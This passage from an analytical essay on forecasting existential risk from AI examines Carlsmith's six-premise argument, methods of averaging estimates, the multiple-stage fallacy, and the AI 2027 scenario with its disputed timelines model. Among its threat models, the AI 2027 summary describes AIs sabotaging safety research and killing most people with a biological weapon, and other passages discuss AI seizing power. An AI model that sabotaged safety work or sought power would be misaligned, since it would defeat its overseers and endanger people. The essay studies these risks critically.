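| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5.1% | 0.2% |
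| Overall estimate given | about 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% compared with his 21%. They gave the last three a combined probability of 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They thought people would probably build dangerous systems, but they were far more confident than he was that people would contain them. A reader who saw only the totals, 1% for them and 5% for him, might have guessed that they doubted such systems would be built.

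Their six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their median overall estimate was 1%. Part of the reason may be that the product of medians needn't equal the median of the products. Suppose three people estimate the probabilities of two premises. Ann says 90% and 10%, Ben says 10% and 90%, and Cara says 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. But multiplying each person's own estimates gives 9% for Ann, 9% for Ben and 4% for Cara, so the median of the products is 9%.

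Some forecasters also gave overall estimates that didn't match the probabilities they gave the individual premises. In the 2022 round, one AI expert's six probabilities multiplied to about 0.4%, but the same person put the overall risk at 15%. For another, the product was less than 0.01% and the overall estimate was 5%. They may have been thinking of disasters that don't require all six premises to be true, or they may have trusted their overall impression more than the arithmetic.

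Some respondents may also have misunderstood the conditions. Answers to premise 6 ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Someone who answered 0.1% might believe that machines would run the world well without us, or might have forgotten that they were supposed to assume humanity had already lost power permanently.

Forecasters gave a much higher figure on a separate question. They were told to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most mental work, exists by 2070. They then estimated the chance that by 2200 humanity would go extinct, or lose most of its future potential, because it had lost control of AGI. The median answer was 6%. This is higher than 1% partly because the question assumes that AGI arrives and allows 130 more years for things to go wrong. It also doesn't mention any intermediate steps. The group gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070, and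 40% of 6% is 2.4%, still more than double the 1%. The later deadline, the missing steps, or both may explain the remaining difference.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only a little towards the superforecasters' numbers. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record.

Other reviewers, including philosophers and AI risk researchers, differed even more. The philosopher David Thorstad's answers came to a total probability of 0.00002%, mainly because he assigned 0.1% to premise 3 and 0.5% to premise 5. Soares put the total above 77%.

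### Rules for combining estimates

When estimates differ this much, the method of combining them can matter more than any single premise. Bates, who entered an AI risk prize competition run by a charity called the Future Fund, collected estimates from people concerned about AI for steps much like Carlsmith's. He mixed their answers to produce a large set of artificial forecasts. The ordinary average of these forecasts was 9.65%, but Bates preferred the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%.

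A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 20% is odds of 0.25. To take the geometric mean of n forecasts, you convert each to odds, multiply the odds, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability.

A smaller example shows why the two averages separate. Imagine an argument with three steps. For each step, half of the experts say 10% and half say 90%. Mixing their answers in every possible way gives eight forecasts:

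- one of 0.1%
- three of 0.9%
- three of 8.1%
- one of 72.9%

The ordinary average is 12.5%, and most of that comes from the single high forecast. The geometric mean of the odds is about 3%. Half of the eight forecasts are below 1%, so a writer could also truthfully report that the risk is probably tiny. Bates's results were similarly lopsided, with about a third of the forecasts below 1% and about 8% above 35%.

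One critic objected that the ordinary average is the right one for making decisions. Suppose you think your chance of winning a bet is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The bet pays $80 if you win and costs you $20 if you lose. Your overall chance of winning is the ordinary average, 25%, so you gain $5 on average and should accept. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If that were your real chance, you would lose about $11 on average and should refuse.

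The critic accepted that the geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool several experts' opinions, but Bates's forecasts are partly expert opinions and partly descriptions of different ways the world might be. Bates agreed that the choice of average determined the headline figure, though he was more interested in the spread. He argued that funders should spend their money differently if most of the danger lies in a few very risky possible worlds.

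The spread can also mislead, because the same total risk can be divided in many ways. The critic pointed out that a 10% risk could be an even chance that the risk is 9.9% or 10.1%, or a one-in-ten chance that it is 99.1% and a nine-in-ten chance that it is 0.1%. Which description matters depends on what the funder can change. If research can influence whether we end up in the dangerous world, it makes little sense to treat that as already settled.

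For decisions, the critic has the better argument, and 9.65% is the fairer summary of Bates's survey. But either figure adds little information about AI beyond what was in the original answers. An author who publishes one should state the averaging rule with it, since the choice of rule alone changed the result sixfold here.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky rejects this style of reasoning. He thinks a writer can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying the probabilities.

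His main example is an election forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, and gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives about 1.6%, and Silver put Trump's chances at 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Based on Silver's numbers, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but his chance on prediction markets, where people bet on events, was about 75%.

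Yudkowsky thinks people who reason this way tend to make three mistakes. They fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same result. And they avoid giving any stage a very high probability, even when it would be justified, because it looks overconfident.

The first mistake is the most interesting, because people can make it even when they know the rule. Suppose in 2015 you thought there was a 10% chance that Trump was a strong candidate who would pass each stage with a probability of 90%. Otherwise he was a weak candidate with a 45% chance at each. His chance of passing the first stage is then

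0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.45 = 49.5%.

If you use that figure for all six stages, his chance of the nomination is about 1.5%. But a candidate who keeps winning is probably strong. The correct calculation is

0.10 × 0.90⁶ + 0.90 × 0.45⁶ ≈ 6%,

or four times as much. After he has passed four stages, the chance that he is strong has risen from 10% to 64%, and his chance of passing the last two is about 59%, not 25%. You could have worked all this out in 2015 without learning anything new about Trump.

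The multiplication rule is sound. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an encyclopaedia-style entry, accepts that a low estimate of Trump's chances may have been reasonable in 2015. Silver's error was more likely in thinking that if Trump survived four stages, he would still have only an even chance at each of the next two.

Yudkowsky's other example is a blog post by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will later revive them. Yudkowsky calls the post "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replies that he did make each probability conditional on the earlier steps going well, and had explained this in a footnote. He left out alternative routes because he thinks there is only one main route to revival. He also denies looking for reasons to be sceptical. He had set a threshold before building the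 model, and would have signed up for cryonics if the result had exceeded it.

Kaufman admits that it's hard to imagine several surprising successes and fully take them in. A comment published alongside Yudkowsky's essay shows how this might have affected Kaufman's model. His numbers gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make revival more likely. The model had around thirty steps, and nobody can reliably make such adjustments to all of them.

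Kaufman's best point is that two bad examples don't show the method usually fails. Businesses use it all the time to predict how many people who see an advertisement will visit the website, start an order and pay. He says these estimates are fairly accurate, and much better than guessing the final figure directly. But businesses have usually watched thousands of customers go through each step, and no one has watched any civilisation go through Carlsmith's six steps, so their success supports his method only a little.

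Soares makes this charge against Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He notes that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. The answer for n steps then tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about, which is 12.5% for three steps and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these two figures, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

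Carlsmith had expected this objection. In an appendix he boiled the argument down to three premises:

- APS systems become possible (65%).
- Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to use (35%).
- The dangerous ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%).

These also come to about 5%. The agreement is only partly reassuring because, as he admits, he chose the new numbers after getting used to the old ones and tried to keep them consistent.

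Soares's numbers for the three premises were about 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He then tried the six-premise version, choosing the numbers quickly, and got about 69%. The extra steps lowered his estimate by eight points even though he was writing about exactly this danger. That effect is too small to explain the gap between 77% and 5%, most of which comes from disagreement about AI and how people will respond to it.

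Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to frighten governments and companies into acting. Soares doubts there will be many accidents that cause a trillion dollars of damage without killing everyone. He also doubts that people would learn from one, and points to how little the world did about biological risks after the coronavirus pandemic. Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling but replied that much smaller nuclear accidents had changed policy. He also said he was thinking of raising his probability for premise 5, because a world that had already suffered a trillion dollars of damage might be closer to losing control than he had assumed.

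### Does survival need many steps?

Carlsmith also reversed the argument, in case people find it more respectable to give low probabilities to frightening claims. He estimated the chance that at least one premise fails, and got about 95% for avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replies that this doesn't test for the fallacy, because safety still requires only one of the steps to fail. Six guesses near 50% would still put the probability of safety near 63 in 64.

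Soares suggests also writing an argument in which *survival* needs several things to go right. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Someone trying to be modest might give these 50%, 75% and 60% (illustrative numbers, not Soares's real estimates), which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The same cautious habits can therefore produce a high or low estimate of risk, depending on which outcome the author splits into steps.

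Carlsmith found the exercise helpful but questioned whether survival needs all three conditions. We might have less than 20 years and still succeed, or a research community that isn't very competent might solve an easy problem. The answer then depends mostly on the probability that all three are necessary, which the example leaves out.

Lifland, in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, makes a similar point using board games. Good players often think about "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He wants analysts to ask how humanity could reach a position where nobody is likely to release a dangerous system, instead of asking whether one system will cause a disaster. For example, major developers might agree to slow down while safer AI systems help watch for dangerous ones.

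The difference matters when there are many developers. Suppose ten companies each have a 95% chance of never releasing a dangerous system, and that these chances are independent. The chance that none of them ever releases one is only about 60%. Someone who pictures a single company while estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fourth premise will probably set it too low.

Lifland's estimates for the six premises were 65, 90, 75, 90, 80 and 95%, which multiply to 30%. He gave the first and last premises the same numbers as Carlsmith, so the sixfold difference between their results comes from the middle four. Carlsmith agreed that he could say more in the report about the need for a state in which no one releases a dangerous system. But he thought a broader focus on winning would bring in too much else, including deliberate misuse of safe AI and futures that are merely disappointing.

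Lists of alternatives can also go wrong in the other direction. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes how someone can exaggerate a risk by listing many separate routes to it and slightly overestimating each. If ten mutually exclusive routes each have a 1% chance, the total is 10%. An author who gives each route 5%, which still sounds modest, gets 50%. In practice, writers rarely add up the numbers. They say that disaster could happen in many ways and leave readers to feel that it must be likely. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a superintelligence has many ways to win could mislead readers in this way.

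Leaving the claim whole can also mislead. Carlsmith points out that an argument with very few premises can hide how much it assumes. In his replies to Soares, he gives the example of a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. This prediction requires several unlikely events, and judging it as a single event overlooks that. He thinks each argument has natural places to divide it, and that finding them takes skill. If one underlying cause would make several steps succeed together, that cause should be its own premise.

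People who agree about an argument can still divide it into different steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims similar to Carlsmith's, but separates the claim that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use from the claim that misaligned systems will seek power. Each extra step lets the author apply evidence to a more precise claim, but also gives the author another chance to lower the final probability. An author can check for this by estimating the probability of the conclusion directly, then from the steps that lead to catastrophe, and then from the steps that lead to survival. If the estimates differ, as they did for Soares and for several superforecasters, the author should publish the difference, because readers can learn more from it about how firm the estimate is than from a single percentage.

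## Writing the future as a dated scenario with a model behind it

Carlsmith's six premises show how likely he thought a catastrophe was, while a scenario describes the events people would see as one unfolded. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI's progress month by month, from clumsy office assistants to machines far beyond human ability. They also published the research behind their dates.

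Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario. His co-authors included Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, the forecaster who had reviewed Carlsmith's report. Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

The story centres on OpenBrain, a fictional American company. By early 2026 its AIs help it improve AI software 1.5 times as fast as humans could alone. In 2027 they take over coding and then the rest of AI research, China steals a copy of the leading model, and within about a year the AIs are far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff notice signs that the AIs are sabotaging safety research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other it slows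 down for a few months, which is just long enough to prevent the catastrophe.

### How the team wrote it

Work began in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and repeated the process. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, games in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and collected comments from over 100 people.

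They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. They finished the disaster ending first, which they considered more likely, and then wrote a second branch from roughly the same starting point. Lifland said in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that they added the second branch because they wanted to show what success would require and worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were. For a while they tried to write a happier ending in which people had much longer to make the AIs safe. They couldn't find political events that would plausibly give people that much time, so in the published version humanity gets lucky.

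Five research supplements cover computing power, timelines, the speed of progress once AIs can code, the goals AIs might have, and security. The figures for computing power went straight into the scenario. The supplement on goals began as a list of possible goals, and the team put the most likely ones into the story. But Lifland told AXRP that the timelines and speed forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. The team made few changes to the story once those forecasts were ready, because moving all of it by a year would have taken a great deal of work.

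The team says almost none of the 100 reviewers looked at the timelines model, which took about 5% as much effort to make as the scenario.

On the largest questions, such as whether the AIs would turn against people, the authors wrote what they thought most likely. On smaller ones they had to commit themselves to something improbable. Lifland recalls giving the AIs' exact goals perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. (Whether such details mislead readers is a separate question.)

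An author who always chooses the most likely event will write a future that is too calm. In Lifland's example, each month has a 3% chance of some great upheaval. The most likely outcome in any given month is that no upheaval happens, but the chance of at least one in three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. *AI 2027* did not always choose the most likely event, but Lifland thinks it may still have had too few surprises.

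### The case for being specific

Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that writing out a complete scenario makes an author notice questions and connections that are missed in a general argument. For example, they had trouble writing the happy ending. It is easy to write "governments then agree to slow down", but much harder to say which government proposes it, in which month, and why its rival believes the offer.

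Analysts also want readers to be able to check their scenarios, so they make specific predictions, such as how much computing power the leading company will have in late 2026. A writer who says only that AI will "transform the economy" can claim success almost whatever happens. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the numbers in AI 2027 with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%.

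The team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios, to get people who disagreed to say what they expected instead. Lifland told AXRP that the entries weren't as exciting as the team had hoped, and that few people had built good new work on the scenario. The scenario did get much more attention than he had expected. Almost a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio recommended it.

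Another reason Lifland gives for writing a story is that it feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument. That may be a good reason to write one, but it doesn't make the story more likely to be true.

AI 2027 calls its own task impossible and compares it to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, but notes that the US military still finds it worth gaming out a war over Taiwan. This comparison supports the project's tabletop exercises better than its published story. Officers can play a war game many times and learn which plans fail without treating any one game as the most likely war, whereas the public mostly saw one timeline with two endings.

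### From fifteen minutes to a superhuman coder

The date depends on when AI companies can automate their own programming, because events in the story speed up after that. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) therefore tried to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 times as many copies of this AI as it has research engineers. Each copy would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

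Their simpler model extends the trend in time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It works in five steps:

1. Start with the best public model of March 2025, which succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes.
2. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central guess was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was 1.5 months, counting 2,000 hours as a year.
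3. Choose how long the horizon takes to double. METR had found about seven months over 2019–2025 but 3.5 months since 2024, and the forecasters settled on about 4.5.
4. Choose whether later doublings take less time, the same time or more. Lifland gave these a 45, 45 and 10% chance, and Jurkovic 40, 50 and 10%.
5. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough. Subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and speed up the whole process as AIs start to help with the research.

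The forecasters were unsure of most of these numbers, so they gave ranges. Lifland thought there was an 80% chance that the required horizon lay between one month and 1,200 years. The computer picks a value at random from each range, calculates an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. If a quarter of the runs produce a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, the estimated chance of that outcome is 25%.

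The effect of the choices in steps 2 and 4 is easy to calculate by hand. Going from 15 minutes to 20,000 hours takes 16.3 doublings, and going from 15 minutes to 250 hours takes 10. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, and leaving out the adjustments in step 5, the waiting times are:

| Length of each doubling | Lifland's target (10 work-years) | Jurkovic's target (1.5 work-months) |
|---|---|---|
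| 10% shorter than the last | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Always the same | 6.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 10% longer than the last | 14.0 years | 5.9 years |

These six answers run from 2027 to 2039, although every row starts from the same measurement and the same 4.5 months.

Lifland preferred a second, more complicated model. It starts when AIs score 1.5 on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which is about what he and Jurkovic thought the best human would score. It then adds the time needed to overcome the remaining difficulties, including 18 months for longer tasks, three for large codebases, six for working without automatic feedback, and 5.5 for problems nobody had thought of. Lifland's central estimates total about 42 months of progress at the 2024 pace, which the model shortens to allow for help from AI.

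Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into this second model. They allowed about 18 months for the lack of feedback, compared with six for Lifland and three for Jurkovic. Their median date was 2032, while Lifland's was 2028 and Jurkovic's was 2027. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, they made their overall forecast a year later, 2033, because governments might intervene and the leading companies might stumble or have other priorities.

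### Infinitely many doublings in under four years

In step 4, the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last has a strange consequence. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.65. If T is the length of the first doubling and each one takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

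As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 10T, however many doublings there are. Here 10T is 45 months:

- The first ten doublings take 29 months and raise the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours.
- The next ten take 10 months and raise it to 131 work-years.
- The next ten take three and a half months and raise it to about 134,000 work-years.
- All the rest, infinitely many of them, fit into the last two months.

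Starting from March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite in December 2028. For 2030, the formula gives a complex number, which has no meaning as a length of time.

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at this curve. One objection was that the result hardly depends on what AI can do today. If the horizon in March 2025 had been 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, reaching the superhuman coder would take about 36 more doublings. If every doubling took 4.5 months, that would add more than 13 years. On the accelerating curve it adds eight months, because the whole infinite series of doublings still has to finish within 45 months.

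A Reddit user tried this change in the real simulation. The median moved to 2035, because about half the runs use other curves, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

In an answer he had added to the *Timelines Forecast* appendix, Lifland argues that nobody should change the starting point without changing anything else. The case for accelerating growth is stronger for long tasks than for short ones, so someone who believed that AIs could manage only 15 nanoseconds should give that curve a much lower probability than 45%. This is reasonable, but it means that users have to notice for themselves when the model's assumptions have stopped making sense.

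METR's data hinted at acceleration, but the recent speed-up rested on only a few models. The other argument for expecting acceleration is about skills. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks may require many new skills, while someone who can complete a 100-year project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and probably needs little more to complete a 500-year one. Lifland also told AXRP that AIs should eventually beat the best humans at tasks of every length, in which case no finite horizon would describe them.

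titotal doubted that this applies to language models, which learn from examples, because there are far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The critique was also sceptical that a horizon could literally be infinite. In a later exchange, titotal pointed out that on the median curve the horizon would grow from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. A company can't gain much computing power or data in five weeks, and the model counts the help it gets from AI researchers separately. So what would cause the improvement?

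Lifland's argument about general skills gives a reason for later doublings to be easier, but it doesn't show that each should be 10% easier than the last. Lifland told AXRP that in the original model they had set the factor to 0.9 simply because it seemed roughly reasonable. The simulation varied most of its other inputs but kept this one fixed. With Lifland's target of 10 work-years, a 5% reduction per doubling gives a wait of 4.2 years, and a 15% reduction gives 2.3 years.

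### What else titotal found, and what the authors conceded

Past data can't settle which curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's time-horizon measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and both matched the data closely. One became infinite by 2030, while the other had reached a few months of work by then.

The label "exponential" was misleading too. In step 5, the model speeds up research as AIs improve in every run, so even the runs with constant doubling times end up accelerating. titotal ran this part of the model backwards and found that it implied AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI had sped up the discovery of better algorithms by 3 to 30%.

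The second model had a different weakness. Lifland and Jurkovic had drawn a curve through past RE-Bench scores to predict when AIs would score 1.5, but the simulation instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen by judgement. Jurkovic's best guess was earlier than any date in the range the curve had suggested.

Perhaps the most damaging finding was about a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons rising steeply towards a superhuman coder in early 2027. No version of the model had produced it. The caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The last data point was 30 minutes instead of 15, and the two earliest points were missing. Alexander and Kokotajlo had shared versions of the graph online with results from new AI systems added, as weak evidence that the forecast was on track. But the line didn't come from the model, so results that matched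 it couldn't support the model.

Lifland had read the critique for factual errors before it appeared. He and Kokotajlo then replied publicly, thanked titotal and paid a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph didn't represent the model's typical path and apologised for it. They dropped an argument for acceleration based on the shrinking delay between building a model and releasing it, which titotal had shown was more likely to count against acceleration. They also agreed that they should have explained the exponential runs and the RE-Bench dates more clearly, and that the RE-Bench step might not belong in the model.

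They disagreed that the model was worthless. They said that forecasters have to include important factors even when no data exist for them, and that adjusting a calculation by judgement is better than leaving it alone. On RE-Bench, for example, a curve fitted without judgement implied that AIs would never score above about 0.5, though people had already written solutions that scored 1.0. They considered their model the "least bad" one available and invited others to improve on it.

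They also stood by their conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. This claim is weaker than it may sound, and much easier to defend. The revised versions still gave it a chance of roughly 25 to 40%, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought it would stay above 10% even for someone who rejected the accelerating curve entirely. The objections from titotal show that the model gives little reason to prefer 2027 to 2032, but few of them show that an early date is impossible.

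The two authors first replied that the critique wouldn't move their overall median much, but later edited the reply to say that it might. That July, Lifland's median for AGI, here meaning AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work, went from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. Another reader, Peter Johnson, had suggested some of these before titotal's post. His suggestions led Lifland to better account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones, and this change alone added 13 months to the simpler model's median.

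The forecasters said they hadn't had time to look closely at the objection about research speed-ups. In December 2025 they disclosed a mistake in that part of the code. The speed-up was supposed to grow from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, reaching 1.87 times at the halfway point. It reached 3.06 times at that point instead, which made the median date for the superhuman coder about nine months earlier.

### What the simulation adds

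A simulation can't create evidence that its inputs lack. If the forecasters guess a range of one month to 1,200 years, running the program 5,000 times will describe that guess in great detail but won't improve it. The results will also seem too certain wherever the forecasters have left out a doubt, as they did with the 10%. The first version should have included the notice that Lifland and Jurkovic added in December 2025, which says the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". They said they saw no way around this because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

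But the model also changed the authors' own forecasts. Early versions gave earlier dates than Lifland expected, and helped move his median for AGI from 2035 to 2032 during 2024. The same work moved Kokotajlo's median later, from 2027 to 2028, in February 2025. People often hold inconsistent beliefs, and they can find the inconsistencies by working through a calculation.

Publishing the model also gave critics something to correct. Nobody could have found a nine-month error in Good's feeling that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the century. titotal could read the 300 or so lines of code, replace the inputs and show exactly what changed. That makes the method more trustworthy over time, but only if critics check the models. It did little to help people who read the scenario in the two months before the critique appeared. They saw graphs and long appendices, and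 many probably assumed the date came from the data.

Authors can do some of the critics' work themselves. In June 2025 Lifland published charts that showed his results without the accelerating curve, without the research speed-ups, and without either. Such charts show readers which judgements matter. It also helps to choose the inputs before seeing what they imply. For a later model, Lifland wrote down his estimates of how much harder various long tasks were than short ones without knowing what date they would produce.

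The team has since become less confident in time horizons. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, says the method has "huge weaknesses" because it is unclear what horizon would be enough and people disagree strongly about the acceleration. The team now relies most on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. They assume that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, and ask when the uplift will reach the level of an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

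Kokotajlo's figures were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1, so it must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. A target of 32 would take about 25 months. That difference of four months is an improvement, because Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the old target made a difference of more than two years on the steady curve.

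The largest uncertainty is now the uplift, or how much AI helps programmers today. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest credible value, based on a METR study that METR itself thought was biased downwards. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. The wait is about 44 months starting from 1.04 and 13 months starting from 4. Researchers can at least hope to measure today's uplift, which they can't do for a task that would take 1,200 years.

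Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and company revenue, gave him almost the same date. He hadn't calculated the results before choosing his inputs, so the agreement made him somewhat more confident. It would be more impressive if different people had supplied the inputs for each method. A forecaster who already expects automated coding in about 2028 may favour inputs that produce that date, and the team admits that this could have happened subconsciously.

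### The year in the title

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* to mean that the team expected superhuman AI in 2027. When they began writing in early 2024, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median estimate for AGI. By the time they published, his median had moved to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. They kept 2027 because it was still the mode, the single most likely year, and because rewriting the story would have taken a lot of work.

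They disclosed this in a footnote on the front page, which said that their medians were somewhat later. Alexander's announcement on Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was only about a one-in-five chance that events would move that fast or faster. But far more people see a title than read a footnote. In November 2025 the team added a paragraph to the scenario's introduction saying that they didn't know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had been their mode.

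Some headlines were still mistaken. The team had released a new model at the end of December, and its website showed results based on Lifland's estimates. *The Guardian*, *The Independent* and other papers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his forecast. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, some of them had compared the team's old mode with the new model's later dates, which were closer to a median, and had attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035.

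Those are still substantial changes in nine months, and they went in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder forward again, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

A story built up stage by stage also tends to finish early, even if every stage is realistic. Suppose that automating code and then automating everything else could each take one, two or nine years, with equal probability. The median for each stage is two years, so a writer who uses the typical length both times will finish in four. But the nine possible totals are

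2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11, 18

and their median is 10 years. Lifland's real forecasts show a milder version of this. He told AXRP that his medians for the automated coder and AGI were about three years apart, 2032 and 2035, although his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years.

It is reasonable to set a scenario in an early year, because preparing for an early arrival may be more urgent than preparing for a late one. Still, Lifland told AXRP that the name AI 2027 made people focus on the date more than the team expected, and that some readers were annoyed to learn that 2027 wasn't the median. A title without a year could have avoided much of this.

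### A scenario that recommends

The team's next large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, also has a year in its title. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced it in July as "what we think should happen, not what will happen". In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 if governments follow the plan, and would have arrived in 2030 without it. Someone who sees only the two titles might conclude that the team has pushed its forecast back by 13 years.

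The labels in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* are much clearer than in 2025. Near the top, it describes itself as "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race. AI companies have to make all their research public, which lets governments see what is being built and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The authors don't expect governments to do this, but they present the later events as predictions of what would follow if governments did.

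The happy ending of *AI 2027* also mixed forecasts and hopes. Its account of how governments would behave was meant as a forecast, while the technical problem turning out to be easy enough was a hope. In the interview, recorded before the new scenario came out, Lifland agreed with the host that the new scenario would do the opposite, combining hoped-for government decisions with a forecast of the technical work.

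The case for detail is stronger here than it was for *AI 2027*. The team thinks most AI policy proposals fail what they call "scenario scrutiny". When someone tries to write a detailed, plausible story in which a proposal succeeds, they find that it's less likely to work than it seemed, or that it has side effects its supporters never mentioned. A plan can pass this test without being the most likely future. Each step only has to lead plausibly to the next, and readers can look for a step that doesn't.

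On the day of the launch, one reader commented under the launch post, praising the detail but objecting that the plan assumes American leaders will come to see AI and rivalry with China as a single problem by 2028. The plan also never considers that the US government might take over the AI companies, which the reader thought could be the more popular choice.

Plan A will be harder to check against events than *AI 2027*, because if the two governments never make the deal, nobody will find out whether the rest of the scenario would have followed.

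## Declining to give probabilities and grading the evidence instead

Carlsmith and *AI 2027* admit that their numbers depend heavily on judgement, but hold that a rough number is better than none. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disagree, at least for policymaking. Their *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that nobody has good grounds for any particular estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and that such estimates mislead policymakers.

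Narayanan and Kapoor object when governments use these probabilities to justify rules that burden people, though they don't mind forecasters publishing them or companies using them. They argue that a liberal democracy shouldn't limit freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. For example, a government that stops companies releasing AI models for anyone to download owes an explanation to everyone who would have used them. If the only explanation is that a forecaster put the risk at 10%, those people have no reasoning to examine.

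### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic in only three ways: with past cases, with a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement.

Past cases are a very good guide to the probability of a coin toss and a fairly good guide to that of a car accident, where an insurer's estimate might change by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses. They are less reliable in politics. When forecasters considered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever left, but they could look at failed negotiations or at countries that had withdrawn from international agreements. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps us judge whether anyone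 will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

This is right, but they concede that AI differs from other subjects only in degree. Nobody has observed a nuclear war between two nuclear powers either, but governments still have to judge which actions would make one more likely.

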